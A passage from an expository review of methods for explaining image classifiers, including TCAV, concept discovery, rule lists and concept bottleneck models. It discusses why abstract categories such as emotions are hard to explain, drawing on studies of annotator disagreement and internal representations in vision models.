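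The regions need names before the software can compare them across images. For scenes, the researchers used a dataset whose objects were already labelled. For birds and cars, they labelled the parts by hand in 15 percent of the images, and software transferred the names to similar-looking images. In a related paper, *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence*, Rathore and Tadepalli (2025) found that the transfer gave the correct name to an average of 84.28 percent of the segments across 158 categories.

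An algorithm then builds a short list of rules by repeatedly adding the rule that covers the most remaining images. Suppose "head and wing" is sufficient in 60 of 100 bird photographs and "tail" in 30 others. "Head and beak" is sufficient in 50, but 40 of these are among the first 60. The algorithm begins with "head and wing", then takes "tail", which adds 30, and finally "head and beak", which adds the last 10. The resulting list isn't always the shortest possible, but finding the shortest one would take far too much computation.

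Vasu and colleagues measured coverage, the share of new images in which at least one minimal sufficient explanation matches a rule on the list. They tested three networks on each dataset. Coverage was 97.2 to 99.3 percent for cars, 56.7 to 59.2 percent for birds and 48.5 to 53.5 percent for scenes such as kitchens. They attribute the low coverage for scenes to the larger vocabulary (150 objects, compared with nine parts for birds or cars) and to the variety within each object class, since beds differ more from one another than car doors do. For kitchens, the rule "background, cabinet and wall" covered 15 percent of the training images but 3 percent of the test images. The lists can also be long, and one model of Aston Martin needed 17 rules.

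All these tests used concrete objects and scenes. Emotions will probably cause more trouble, because the rules already missed about half of the scenes, which resemble emotional photographs more than the cars do. Blurring is also a poor way to remove a mood. A blurred photograph of a playground at dusk is still dark, so the classifier might keep most of its score for "sad" no matter which small region stayed sharp. The method would then list that region as sufficient, although most of the score came from the darkness.

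High coverage also doesn't mean that the rules separate one label from another, because, as Rathore and Tadepalli point out, the same explanation might hold for several classes. The rule "human face" could cover most "sad" photographs and most "amusement" photographs. Their experiments with spatial relations are more promising for emotions, which often depend on how things in a picture relate. They replaced rules such as "head and body" with rules such as "head above body". The relational rules covered more images of birds and cars than the originals, but not more of the objects in ImageNet, a large general dataset. Relations such as "above" and "left of" are also much simpler than the relation between a rose and a tombstone.

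### Querying a database of explanations

A complete set of rules for a large network can run to thousands, too many to read through. *GLARE* (Vasu and Mangannavar, 2026) therefore stores the minimal sufficient explanations of individual images in a database and lets people ask about them in ordinary language. A user might type "What percentage of bedroom images contain both bed and wall?" The language model Gemma 2 9B translates the question into SQL, the standard database query language. The software runs the query, and a second language model turns the result into a sentence, accompanied by example images with the important objects marked.

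This design helps with the averaging problem because a user can ask which objects are important together and then look at the images behind the number. When asked what appears with sculptures in living rooms, the system answered that walls did in 80 percent of cases and sofas in 60 percent. These percentages come from only 15 images (12 with walls and 9 with sofas), which a user could not tell from the answer sentence alone.

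Vasu and Mangannavar trained the translating model on 50,000 artificial questions, generated from 24 patterns. On 500 new questions of the same kinds, about a dataset of scenes, 95.2 percent of its queries returned the correct result, compared with 74.4 percent for a simpler program that matched fixed phrases. Without further training, the model reached 89.6 percent on a database for Pascal VOC, a dataset with different objects. It answered all the test questions about pairs of objects correctly, but only 49 percent of those about larger combinations, which a user would need for a strategy involving three or four objects.

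Accuracy fell to 35.0 percent on 300 questions with unfamiliar wording or new kinds of query, and was 12 percent for informal wording. Nearly all the queries still ran, because the model tends to fall back on the closest familiar pattern. Vasu and Mangannavar describe this as graceful degradation, but for a user it may be worse than an error message, because the system returns a plausible number that answers a different question, with nothing to indicate the mistake.

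These percentages measure how well the system translates questions into queries, not whether the stored explanations are faithful or whether people understand the classifier better after using it. GLARE, like the rule lists, was tested on concrete objects and scenes, with no emotion labels. Someone who built such a database for "sad" photographs could ask how often a bench was important, but could ask about dusk only if the annotators had labeled it.

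## Global explanations stated in concepts

Object detectors and annotated datasets limit an explanation to things that someone has already named. Several other methods let users choose the concepts. A concept is a property that people can recognise, such as "dim light" or "crying face". The user defines it with example pictures or a few words, and the software measures how the classifier's scores depend on the concept.

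### The TCAV score

The best-known method of this kind is Testing with Concept Activation Vectors, or TCAV, which Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. Suppose a user wants to know whether the playground classifier relies on dim light when it labels pictures "sad". The user collects about 30 photographs taken in dim light and a set of random ones. The software runs the classifier on all of them and records the activations in one chosen layer.

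The layer's m activations define each photograph as a point in m-dimensional space. A linear classifier finds the flat boundary that best separates the dim photographs from the random ones. The concept activation vector v is an arrow of length one at right angles to this boundary, pointing towards the dim side. Moving a picture's activations along v makes them more like those of a dim photograph.

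The software then takes each picture x labelled "sad" and computes the gradient of the raw score for "sad" with respect to the layer's activations, much as Grad-CAM does. Multiplying this gradient by v gives the directional derivative, which is the rate at which the score would rise if the activations moved slightly towards dim light:

S(x) = ∇h(x) · v

The TCAV score is the share of the label's pictures for which this value is positive:

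TCAV = (number of "sad" pictures with S(x) > 0) / (number of "sad" pictures)

Suppose the layer has only two activations, v is (0.6, 0.8), and the dataset contains five sad pictures:

| Picture | Gradient | S(x) for "dim light" |
|---|---|---|
| Empty playground at dusk | (2, 1) | 1.2 + 0.8 = 2.0 |
| Grave in fog | (1, 0.5) | 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.0 |
| Hospital corridor | (0.5, 0.25) | 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5 |
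| Rain on a window | (−0.5, 0.5) | −0.3 + 0.4 = 0.1 |
| Child crying in sunlight | (1, −1) | 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2 |

Four of the five values are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.8. The 2.0 for the playground is a local explanation, and the 0.8 is a global one.

S(x) measures how sensitive the score is to a little more dim light. It can be positive even for a photograph taken at noon, so neither number measures whether dim light is present in a picture. A user who reads 2.0 as "dim light contributed two points to the score" has misread it.

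The user also has to choose a layer. Kim and colleagues found that the linear classifier could pick out colours in every layer of the networks they tested, but recognised objects and people better in later layers. A test for "crying face" in an early layer might fail only because the network has not yet combined edges into faces.

Any set of pictures, even a random one, produces a vector, so TCAV includes a significance test. The software repeats the procedure, typically 500 times, with a different batch of random photographs each time, and checks whether the scores differ reliably from 0.5. In a test on zebras, this check removed some high scores for "dotted" and left "striped" as the most important concept.

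### Restoring the magnitude

The TCAV score ignores the size of the derivatives. Suppose the derivatives for the concept "wooden bench" are 0.01 for four of the sad pictures and −3 for the fifth. Its TCAV score is 0.8, the same as dim light's, although its average derivative is −0.59 and dim light's is 0.68. Counting signs prevents one picture with an extreme gradient from dominating the result, but it can make a trivial influence look strong. Kim and colleagues point out that the score depends only on the sign and that one could use a measure that includes magnitude.

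*Visual-TCAV* (De Santis, Campi and colleagues, 2024) measures how much a concept contributes to a network's raw score for a class. The software raises all the activations in a layer from zero to their values for a given picture in 300 small steps, and adds up the gradients along the way to give each activation a share of the score. It then adds up the positive shares, giving more weight to the feature maps that respond to the concept and to the places in the picture where the concept appears. The total is the local explanation for that picture. For a picture of an ox that a network had labelled "dalmatian", the concept "spotted" accounted for more than half of the raw score. Averaging these values over many pictures, usually 200, gives a global explanation.

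Both groups tested their methods on networks that could use either an object or a written clue. Kim and colleagues added captions to pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, varied the share of wrong captions between networks, and then tested each network on pictures without captions. TCAV scores closely matched the results. De Santis and colleagues used the same three classes with small coloured letter tags, and put wrong tags on the test pictures. As the share of tagged training pictures rose, test accuracy fell, which showed that the networks had come to depend on the tags. TCAV scores in these networks were high for both objects and tags and mostly did not reflect the shift, while the new measure did. De Santis and colleagues were testing their own method against a rival, but the result is what one would expect from a score that counts signs.

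One of their networks had learned to classify a picture as "zebra" whenever the tags for the other two classes were missing, whether or not the zebra tag was there. The new measure correctly gave the zebra tag almost no importance. But it adds up evidence from things that are present, so it could not show that the network was relying on the absence of the other tags. The measure would have the same problem with a classifier that labels a playground "sad" because there are no children in it.

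For a concept that appears in only some pictures of a class, such as pews in churches, De Santis and colleagues average only over the pictures that contain it. This avoids EmoCAM's bias towards common objects, but the user then needs a separate count of how often the concept occurs. Users also can't add the values for different concepts, because those for "dim light" and "dusk" may count the same activations, and they can't use the method to check whether their list has left out something important.

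### Finding concepts without a list

TCAV tests only the concepts that the user chooses. If the playground classifier relies on wet asphalt, a user who tests only dim light, benches and crying faces won't discover this. Concept discovery methods address this problem by searching the classifier's activations for recurring patterns. *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery* (Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues, 2025) presents a recent example, HU-MCD.

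HU-MCD first uses the Segment Anything Model, a general-purpose segmentation network, to cut the pictures of a class into regions. Grobrügge and colleagues used 400 pictures per class. The classifier then processes each region separately, and a masking procedure keeps the rest of the picture from influencing the activations. HU-MCD clusters regions with similar activations, and each cluster becomes a candidate concept. For "sad" pictures, one cluster might contain dark skies and another bare ground. The clusters have no names, so a person has to look at typical regions and decide what they have in common.

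A concept in HU-MCD can cover several directions in the space of activations, whereas TCAV represents each concept by only one. The software splits the raw score into a contribution from each concept and a remainder that no concept explains. The playground's raw score for "sad" was 3, which might consist of 1.4 from dark sky, 0.9 from bare ground, 0.2 from swings and a remainder of 0.5. This split is the local explanation, and for the global one the software splits the final layer's weights for "sad" in the same way. A large remainder would show the user that the concepts miss much of what the classifier uses.

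Grobrügge and colleagues tested HU-MCD on ten ImageNet classes, including zebras, airliners and police vans. They showed 41 participants pictures with one region highlighted and asked them to match each region to one of five concepts from the same class, each represented by example regions. Participants were right 70.2 percent of the time with HU-MCD, compared with 42.9 percent for ACE and 31.2 percent for MCD, two earlier concept discovery methods, and 20 percent expected by chance. They found 67.1 percent of HU-MCD's concepts recognisable. The matching task measured whether the concepts were coherent and distinct from one another, which is necessary for understanding the classifier but does not show that participants understood it.

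To test faithfulness, the researchers hid the concepts in each picture, starting with the most important one. The network's accuracy fell faster when they used HU-MCD's ranking than when they used the rankings from the two earlier methods. HU-MCD also identified human hands as a concept for "tailed frog", presumably because people often hold the frogs in the training pictures. A user with a prepared list of frog parts would probably have missed this.

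All ten classes are concrete objects, and the method's dependence on regions could be a problem for emotions. The Segment Anything Model can cut out a sky or a bench, but dusk affects every region. HU-MCD might therefore divide the effect of the light among "dark sky", "dark ground" and "dark trees", and a user would have to notice what these have in common.

### From one picture to concept images

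Concept Relevance Propagation (CRP) also works without a prepared list, but it starts from a single picture. It builds on an older technique that divides a label's raw score among the units of the last layer according to how much each contributed, then divides each unit's share among the units before it, and so on back to the pixels. The older technique usually produces one saliency map in which all the contributions overlap. CRP restricts the backward pass to one filter at a time, so each filter gets its own map and share of the score.

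A filter has no name either, so CRP uses concept images to show what it responds to. These are pictures from a dataset in which the filter contributed most to a prediction, cropped to the parts that mattered. For the playground, the filter with the largest share might have a map that covers the sky, and concept images of a street at night, an unlit room and a winter field. The user could conclude that this filter responds to darkness. If the concept images showed a swimming pool, a blue car and a summer sky, colour would be a better explanation.

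CRP chooses concept images by how much a filter contributes to the label, because a filter can be highly active in a picture without having much effect on the label. The same filter can therefore have different concept images for different labels. For example, a filter for faint light might be illustrated with candles for "contentment" and with empty streets for "sad".

CRP thus combines local and global explanations. The map and the share of the score apply to the playground photograph, while the concept images show how the filter behaves across a dataset. They don't fully explain "sad", because other sad pictures may depend on different filters. The user also has to guess the common property from a few examples. Night streets and winter fields are both dark and empty, so concept images alone can't show which property the filter detects.

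### Sets of concepts

Scoring each concept separately can hide how concepts combine. Suppose the playground is dimly lit and empty, and either concept is enough for the classifier to label it "sad". Removing only one leaves the label unchanged, so a user who tests one concept at a time would conclude that neither matters.

Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) deal with this in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* by testing sets of concepts. An abductive explanation is a minimal set that is sufficient for the label, so the label stays the same when the software erases every other concept on the list. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set whose removal changes the label. The playground has two abductive explanations, "dim light" and "emptiness", and one contrastive explanation containing both. Vasu and colleagues' minimal sufficient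 explanations follow the same logic but consist of regions of the picture, and a region can't represent light or emptiness.

The method needs no example pictures because it takes its concepts from CLIP, a network trained on images paired with text. CLIP converts captions about dim light into a vector. A linear mapping connects the classifier's activations to CLIP's, so the software can erase the concept in CLIP's space and pass the result back to the classifier. This helps with concepts that are easy to describe but hard to photograph. However, the explanation depends on what CLIP associates with the words and on how well the mapping fits.

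A list of 300 concepts has too many combinations to check, so Canizales and colleagues assume that restoring an erased concept never moves the classifier away from its original label. They report evidence for this in the networks they tested, but the assumption is doubtful for emotions. Given a picture of a smiling clown alone in the rain, the classifier might output "sad" when only "rain" is kept, then switch to "amusement" when "smile" is restored.

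To explain a behaviour, such as labelling trucks wrongly, the software finds the sets for each picture and counts how often each one occurs. The tests covered three types of network on animals, everyday objects and satellite images. Some results showed that a network relied on the background. For one picture of a ship, "harbour" alone was sufficient. Canizales and colleagues report that a few short explanations cover most of the pictures that share a behaviour, but the complete output is much longer. For correctly labelled cars, one search algorithm found an average of about 43 sufficient sets per picture, and 548 after the software also tried sets it had found for other cars. One of the three erasure methods produced no sufficient sets within the time allowed in any of the four main tests.

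### Models that must decide through concepts

A concept bottleneck model has its concepts built in, whereas the methods so far explain a classifier after training. One part of the network predicts named concepts from the picture, and another part predicts the label from those concepts. *Interpretable Concept-based Deep Learning Framework for Multimodal Human Behavior Modeling* (Li and Mahmoud, 2025) applies a version of this design, the Attention-Guided Concept Model, to facial expressions, and so to expressed emotion.

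The visual concepts in Li and Mahmoud's network are 18 facial action units (coded movements of facial muscles), gaze direction, and head pose. For video with sound, the network adds six voice concepts: pitch, pitch variation, pitch stability, loudness, loudness variation, and speech rate. Training penalizes the network for predicting the wrong emotion or concept and for attending to the wrong part of the face. Li and Mahmoud point out that naming the concepts is useful because raising and lowering the corners of the lips occur in the same place but suggest opposite emotions, so a saliency map that highlights the mouth doesn't show which movement the network detected.

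People often expect an interpretable model to be less accurate, but this one did slightly better than ordinary networks on still images:

| Model | RAF-DB, 7 labels (%) | AffectNet, 7 labels (%) | AffectNet, 8 labels (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention-Guided Concept Model | 94.40 | 69.45 | 65.62 |
| Best ordinary network in the comparison | 92.57 | 67.86 | 64.69 |
| Small network given only measured features such as action units | 67.04 | 40.23 | 37.11 |

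On the video dataset Aff-Wild2, its F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, was 47.52 percent with sound, just below the best ordinary model's 48.93 percent.

In the last row of the table, a network that received only measured features such as action units did far worse than the concept model, which supposedly decides through much the same information. Measurement errors may explain part of the gap. But the concept model represents each concept as a list of trained numbers, which can carry more information than the concept's name suggests. The numbers for "lip corners raised" might also encode wrinkles, age or lighting. If so, an explanation stated in the named concepts leaves out some of what determined the label. Attention to the mouth is also weak evidence that the network learned on its own that the mouth matters, because the training rewarded it for attending to it.

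The design also has practical drawbacks. Every training picture needs a value for every concept. Li and Mahmoud used the program OpenFace to supply action units where annotations were missing, so the model may have learned OpenFace's mistakes. They trained it on a workstation with two high-end graphics cards. A user who wants to explain EmoNet would have to train a new model, and the explanations would then describe that model instead of EmoNet. The concept list also suits only pictures of people. Facial action units can't describe the playground, so a classifier of evoked emotion would need a different list, perhaps one based on EmoSet's six attributes, and somebody would have to decide whether to include "emptiness".

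### Data, learnability and the number of concepts

In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023) raise three objections to this family of methods. The first is that the explanations depend on the probe dataset, the pictures with labelled concepts that a method uses to produce them. When the researchers explained the same scene classifier with two different probe datasets, the main concepts for a hockey arena were "grandstand", "goal", "ice rink" and "scoreboard" with one dataset, and "plaything" and "road" with the other.

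The choice of dataset also affected TCAV. Ramaswamy and colleagues computed vectors for 32 concepts from each dataset and compared the vectors for the same concept by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. The average was below 0.1, even though each vector recognised its concept well in its own dataset. This undermines the idea that a network has one direction for each concept. For example, a vector for "dim light" computed from film stills may point in a very different direction from one computed from holiday sunsets. The final explanations might still agree, because different vectors can produce similar TCAV scores.

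Another objection is that some concepts are harder to learn than the label they are supposed to explain. One method listed "toilet", "shower", "countertop", "bathtub" and "screen door" as the most important concepts for bathrooms. Ramaswamy and colleagues measured how well a simple model could recognise bathrooms and each of these concepts from a network's activations. On a scale where 100 is perfect, bathrooms scored 43.3, while the five concepts ranged from 39.9 for toilets to 9.6 for screen doors. If a network can hardly detect screen doors, it probably doesn't use them to recognise bathrooms. They may simply occur in the same pictures. This objection may be weaker for emotions when the concepts are simple, since brightness is surely easier to learn than sadness, but it applies fully to concepts such as "tension between two people".

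The remaining objection is that people can't use many concepts. Ramaswamy and colleagues showed 125 participants scenes with either explanations based on 8, 16 or 32 concepts or example pictures for each label. Participants given concepts marked which ones were present in each scene. They found 71.7 percent of those present when the list had 8 concepts and 56.8 percent when it had 32, and the median time per picture rose from 17 to 46 seconds. The label implied by their answers matched the classifier's in about 64 percent of cases, regardless of the list's length. Participants given example pictures chose the right label from four options 60 percent of the time and took only 12 seconds.

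Ramaswamy and colleagues derive an upper limit of 32 concepts, mainly because 82 percent of participants preferred 8, 16 or 32 concepts and only 6 percent preferred 64. More importantly, even the short lists were barely better than examples at helping people predict the classifier's output.

Later methods address parts of this criticism. HU-MCD takes its concepts from pictures of the class itself, which avoids a mismatched probe dataset. It also groups regions by the classifier's own activations, so its concepts are less likely to be things the classifier can't detect. Its user study used at most ten concepts per class. Canizales and colleagues replace the probe pictures with text, but text is also an outside source, and they use hundreds of sets per picture, despite the advice to keep explanations short. No experiment described here shows that the concepts from these methods help people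 predict what an emotion classifier will do.

### Explaining "sad" with "loneliness"

For an emotion classifier, the most natural concepts to test are often abstract too. A user might test whether "loneliness" matters for "sad" and get a TCAV score of 0.9, but this doesn't show what the classifier detects in the picture. The vector for "loneliness" separates the user's example pictures from random ones using any features the layer encodes, which could be single figures, empty benches or blue tones. Kim and colleagues found a similar case when they made a vector for the concept "CEO" and sorted pictures of stripes by their similarity to it. The top three were pinstripes, probably because of the suits and ties in the example pictures.

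The explanation can also be circular. People who collect pictures of loneliness will tend to choose sad ones, so the vector may point in nearly the same direction as "sad". A high score would then show only that sad pictures resemble other sad pictures. Adding pictures of happy people who are alone, such as hermits and solo travellers, would help separate the two, but the user would first have to decide whether these people count as lonely.

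Concepts such as "one person", "empty seats" and "dim light" avoid this problem, because people can check them against a picture with little interpretation. The explanation then becomes a list of visible details, and the viewer has to work out why they would lead a classifier to the label "sad".

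## What makes a category abstract and why that hampers explanation

Pointing to stripes and hooves is enough to explain the label "zebra" because they are parts of the animal. Someone explaining the label "sadness" might point to dim light and empty seats, but these are not parts of sadness, which limits how much a single explanation can reveal.

### A definition and five cases

*Seeing the Intangible* (Martinez Pandiani and Presutti, 2024) surveys research on classifying images by abstract categories and takes its definition from cognitive science. Abstract concepts such as violence, freedom and danger refer to complex situations, not to a single, perceptually bounded object. Their content also varies more than that of concrete concepts, both between people and within one person. The lack of a single, bounded object is enough to define a category as abstract. Leaving variation out of the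 definition lets researchers test whether abstract categories also vary more, instead of assuming it.

The category "zebra" is concrete because every zebra is a bounded object. One picture may show only a striped flank and another only a head above tall grass, but both parts belong to the same kind of body, so anyone who knows what a zebra looks like can see why both pictures get the label.

In Nautilus' *How Does Your Brain Know a Cat Is a Cat?*, the neuroscientists Lisa Feldman Barrett and Earl Miller argue that the brain identifies even a cat by starting with a prediction based on past experience and constructing the category for the occasion, rather than by adding up whiskers and paws. If they are right, the brain partly constructs concrete categories too. Whiskers are still a much better guide to "cat" than any visible detail is to "sadness", so concrete and abstract categories still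 differ in degree.

A smile is a shape of the mouth, so it is concrete, even though people often treat it as a sign of happiness. The smiling faces in EmoSet's fear pictures show that a smile does not always indicate happiness, but in posed photographs the two nearly coincide. In *Development and validation of a face database*, 459 Brazilian adults judged photographs of 29 people showing basic emotions. They recognised happiness 97.63 percent of the time but fear only 43.91 percent, often confusing it with surprise. For a classifier of posed faces, "happiness" is therefore close to a concrete category, faces with a smile.

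"Party" is harder to classify because it is abstract by the missing-object test, yet people rarely disagree about whether a photograph shows one. Balloons, cake and drinks are typical of parties, but none is required, so the category has no single bounded object. Martinez Pandiani and Presutti divide the higher levels of image meaning into four groups, and they put events such as parades in a "commonsense" group on which viewers mostly agree.

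Danger is one of the survey's examples. A knife is dangerous in a toddler's hand but much less so in a closed drawer, so the category depends on how things relate to each other. It also depends on what might happen next, which a photograph can't show.

Martinez Pandiani and Presutti separate emotions from abstract concepts, although they note that the two may overlap. Their definition gives little reason for the separation, since a sad image may show an empty playground or a funeral, and these have no object in common that could count as the sadness. A posed sad face, however, has a fairly definite form, with lowered lip corners and raised inner brows. So the label "sad" can be nearly concrete for a classifier of posed faces and fully abstract for a classifier of evoked emotion.

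### Abstract, vague and subjective

Abstractness is different from vagueness and subjectivity, though it is easily confused with them. A category is vague if it has borderline cases, and subjective if the right answer depends on who is judging. "Mountain" is concrete but vague, because no exact height separates mountains from hills. "Comfortable chair" is concrete but subjective. "Stolen goods" is abstract because a stolen bicycle and a stolen painting need not look alike, but whether something was stolen is usually a matter of fact.

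Sadness is abstract, vague and subjective. Each of these can make annotators disagree about a picture, but the remedies differ. If a category is only vague, annotators will disagree mostly about borderline pictures, and an agreed cut-off will remove most of the disagreements. If it is abstract but factual, more information helps. For example, two people who disagree about whether a fallen cable is dangerous can find out whether it is live. Expressed emotion is partly like this, because the person in the photograph did feel something, even if the picture doesn't reveal it. For evoked emotion, the only facts are the viewers' own responses, so the remedy is to record how those responses were distributed.

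Widhoelzl and Takmaz (2024), in *Decoding Emotions in Abstract Art*, give an example from FeelingBlue, a dataset of abstract paintings. Annotators looked at four paintings at a time and chose the one that most evoked a given emotion. They chose Antonio Sanfilippo's *Composizione*, a pattern of red and black shapes, five times for anger and three times for fear. Two of the four people who judged it chose it for both emotions at different times. One of them saw the red fighting the black, and also saw the black shapes running away from the red. Widhoelzl and Takmaz needed one label per painting, so they used the most frequent one, "anger", and acknowledged that this was a simplification.

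A classifier that answered "fear" for *Composizione* would therefore be wrong by the dataset's standard. A good explanation of its answer would look like an explanation of an error, even if it highlighted exactly what an annotator had cited when choosing fear. Anyone judging an explanation of an emotion label needs to know how the annotators' answers were divided, and a single label per picture hides this.

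### How much pictures and judgements vary

Tater, Schulte im Walde and Frassinelli (2024), in *Unveiling the mystery of visual attributes of concrete and abstract concepts*, tested whether the variety of a noun's images indicates how abstract the noun is. They chose 500 highly abstract and 500 highly concrete nouns, based on ratings from 1 (clearly abstract) to 5 (clearly concrete). For each noun they collected up to 25 images from Bing and up to 500 from a collection of Flickr photographs. They measured how similar a noun's images were to one another in colour, texture, shape, objects and other respects. They then used a model to predict from these similarities alone whether the noun was abstract or concrete.

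Simple features such as colour and texture, used in combination, gave better predictions than any others tested, including features from a Vision Transformer, a modern image network. How a noun's images vary therefore carries information about how abstract the noun is, but abstract nouns do not always have more varied images. Images of "affordability", for example, closely resembled one another, while images of "banana" differed a great deal.

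Some of the study's highest scores are also less meaningful than they seem because the data contained far more concrete nouns than abstract ones. With 500 Flickr images per noun, every basic feature reached an F1 score above 0.84 for concrete nouns. But only 151 abstract nouns had that many images, compared with 463 concrete ones, so a model that always answered "concrete" would score 0.86. The Bing results are better evidence because the researchers balanced the two classes, and the model did about equally well on both.

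The object detector in this study could detect more than 9,000 kinds of object, including 330 of the 500 concrete nouns, but on average it found an object in only 10 percent of a noun's images. This incidental result matters for explanations that depend on object detectors, such as EmoCAM's.

People's descriptions of images vary as well. *AbsVis* (Tater, Frassinelli and Schulte im Walde, 2025) collected 14,175 answers to the question of which abstract ideas, such as mercy or peace, 675 images convey, with 21 answers per image and a written explanation for each answer. Some answers came from people and the rest from two multimodal language models, Qwen and LLaVA. The people named more varied ideas than the models did. This fits the claim that abstract categories differ from person to person, but it compares people with models, so it doesn't show that people vary more about abstract categories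 such as mercy than about concrete ones such as bananas.

The researchers also collected 2,680 judgements of which answers people preferred. People most often preferred ideas that both people and models had named, and a written explanation made an idea seem to fit the image better, whether a person or a model had produced it. This is a reason for caution when using an emotion classifier, because a plausible explanation could make the label "sad" more convincing even if it doesn't reflect how the classifier chose that label.

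The clearest evidence that people disagree about emotion comes from paintings. For *Caught on canvas*, Thurtle, Zavagno and colleagues (2026) cropped 116 faces from European paintings made between 1400 and 1900. Each of 152 participants saw one of two sets of these faces and chose which of six basic emotions best fit each face. A face counted as showing a basic emotion if at least 68 percent of participants chose the same one and a separate measure of agreement was high enough. Sixty-one faces met this standard and 55 did not.

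The exact split depends on the 68 percent threshold, which the researchers chose, and participants could not answer "none of these" or name two emotions. But the researchers had used facial movements associated with the six emotions to help select the faces, so it is striking that participants still reached no clear majority on nearly half of them.

The disagreement was not random. For Jules Bastien-Lepage's *Joan of Arc*, 71 people chose fear most often, but sadness and surprise also came up more often than chance would predict. Thurtle and colleagues call such expressions "multifaceted" and describe them as layered or uncertain, but a classifier's percentages can't distinguish a layered expression from an uncertain one. Northeastern Global News' *AI can read your face. But are your feelings an open book?* (2026) reports that software in 2005 rated the Mona Lisa 83 percent happy, 9 percent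 disgusted, 6 percent fearful and 2 percent angry. If the percentages came from a softmax function, they could equally describe a mixture of emotions or a plainly happy face that was somewhat hard for the software to classify.

Conversely, one emotion can take many forms. According to InternetUA's *Від усмішки Мони Лізи до судових вироків* (2026), which summarises an article by Barrett and colleagues in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, people in Western studies scowl in only 35 percent of cases when they are angry. In the rest, they may do anything from falling silent to banging on a table. A classifier that required a scowl for the label "anger" would miss about two thirds of cases of anger, and a saliency map of a scowling face would not reveal this problem.

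### One internal feature or many cues

A classifier might respond to sadness through one internal feature that is active for every sad picture, or through many separate cues. The last layer always has a single feature for each category, such as EmoNet's score for awe, which is one weighted sum. How the evidence is organised before that sum is an open question.

Deng, Ju and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Probing for Internal Visual Representations in Multimodal Large Language Models*, looked for internal features by changing a model's activations and observing what it then wrote. They tested six multimodal language models on objects, visual styles, emotions and 20 abstract ideas such as justice and danger. The pictures for the emotions came from EmoSet. For each item, the researchers ran the model on 100 pairs of pictures, one showing the item (x⁺) and one not (x⁻). They recorded the activations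 h in one layer and averaged the differences:

v = (1/100) Σ_i (h(x_i⁺) − h(x_i⁻))

They then gave the model another input and added the vector v to its activations in that layer. The attempt succeeded if the model mentioned the item. They repeated this for each layer to measure how strong the effect was at its peak and how evenly it was spread across layers. Their measure of evenness is one minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality. In a model with ten layers, it would be 1 if the vector worked equally well in all of them and 0.1 if it worked in only one.

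These are the averages over the six models:

| Kind of item | Highest success rate | Evenness of success rate | Evenness of similarity in meaning | Evenness of rise in the word's raw score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 0.587 | 0.071 | 0.024 | 0.932 |
| Visual styles | 0.257 | 0.338 | 0.053 | 0.965 |
| Emotions | 0.754 | 0.341 | 0.052 | 0.899 |
| Abstract ideas | 0.253 | 0.429 | 0.038 | 0.942 |

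Deng and colleagues conclude that models store objects in a few layers and spread abstract ideas across the whole network. Only the success rates support this clearly. For all four kinds of item, the effect was concentrated in a few layers when measured by how close the model's text came in meaning to the item, and spread almost evenly when measured by the raw score for the item's name. Deng and colleagues also suggest that larger models use their extra layers to spread abstract ideas out. But the widest spread, 0.732, came from a model with 8 billion parameters, and the two largest models, with 27 and 32 billion, both scored about 0.41.

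Emotions were easier to induce than anything else in the test, including objects, but the method would produce a single vector for each emotion even if the models had no single feature for it. Suppose a model handles crying faces, graves and dusk separately. Averaging over 100 sad pictures would combine the three into one vector, and adding that vector would activate all of them at once. EmoSet also has no pairs of pictures that differ only in emotion, so a vector for contentment may include brightness or anything else that tends to accompany contentment. Subtracting a vector did make models mention an item less often, but the researchers report that result for objects.

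In *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers*, Ding, Ma and colleagues (2026) looked directly for separate cues. Metonymy means using one thing to stand for a related one, such as fire for anger. They collected 269,610 icons for 1,355 abstract words that are easy to picture, and used a language model to record the things visible in each icon. They chose icons because these have little background to complicate the analysis. Their main tests used CLIP's image network, which ranked the intended word first for 74.3 percent of the icons.

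To trace how CLIP arrived at a word, Ding and colleagues approximated part of each layer with a transcoder, a small added network that rewrites the layer's output as a sum of learned features. Only a limited number of these features are active at a time. The software works backwards from the word's score and computes how much each feature contributed to later features. It names each feature after the visible things that tend to be present when the feature is active. One path to "merry", for example, ran through features for snowflakes and the colour white.

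Colours and simple shapes dominated the early layers, and the share of objects, written text and abstract ideas grew in later ones. Ding and colleagues asked people to judge 300 of the strongest links between a cue and a word. Where a majority agreed, 74.6 percent of the cues had a recognisable relation to their word, compared with 22.9 percent when the researchers mismatched cues and words. They then added noise to the features that contributed most. When fairly strong noise affected half of the total contribution, the probability of the correct word fell to about a seventh, while the same noise in randomly chosen features had very little effect.

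This is good evidence that CLIP recognises "angry" icons through cues such as flames and frowning faces. The evidence for the names of those cues is weaker, because the noise test confirms that a feature matters but not that "fire" is the right description. The software also names features only after things visible in the icon, so it cannot report that something is missing. Designers use conventional symbols so that icons can be understood at a glance. A photograph of a playground at dusk contains no such symbol, and CLIP may treat it differently.

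A user could not easily have guessed the cues in advance. Ding and colleagues found a correlation of only about 0.07 between a cue's importance and how often its name appeared with the abstract word in CLIP's training captions.

Abstract paintings contain no symbols, and Widhoelzl and Takmaz tested CLIP on 901 of them from FeelingBlue. For each painting, CLIP chose which of five sentences about emotions matched best. The better of two versions was right 29.12 percent of the time, which is above the 20 percent expected from random guessing but below the 35.4 percent it would have achieved by always answering "disgust". The smaller version labelled only one painting "sadness".

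The researchers then ignored the sentences and predicted each test painting's emotion from the labels people had given the ten paintings most similar to it according to CLIP. Accuracy rose to 47.51 percent, so CLIP's activations contain information about emotion that comparing paintings with the emotion words doesn't capture. One explanation is that paintings evoking sadness form several small, visually distinct groups, so comparing a painting with its neighbours works better than comparing it with one description. The experiment doesn't rule out the simpler explanation that the sentences were poorly worded, and changing the wording did alter the results considerably.

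Colour was one cue, but it explained only part of the outcome. Widhoelzl and Takmaz found that CLIP's labels followed familiar associations, such as red with anger, more closely than people's labels did. In the paintings people had labelled, red was only slightly more common for anger than for happiness, and blue was more common for happiness than for sadness. CLIP did not always follow convention either, and linked blue mainly to fear.

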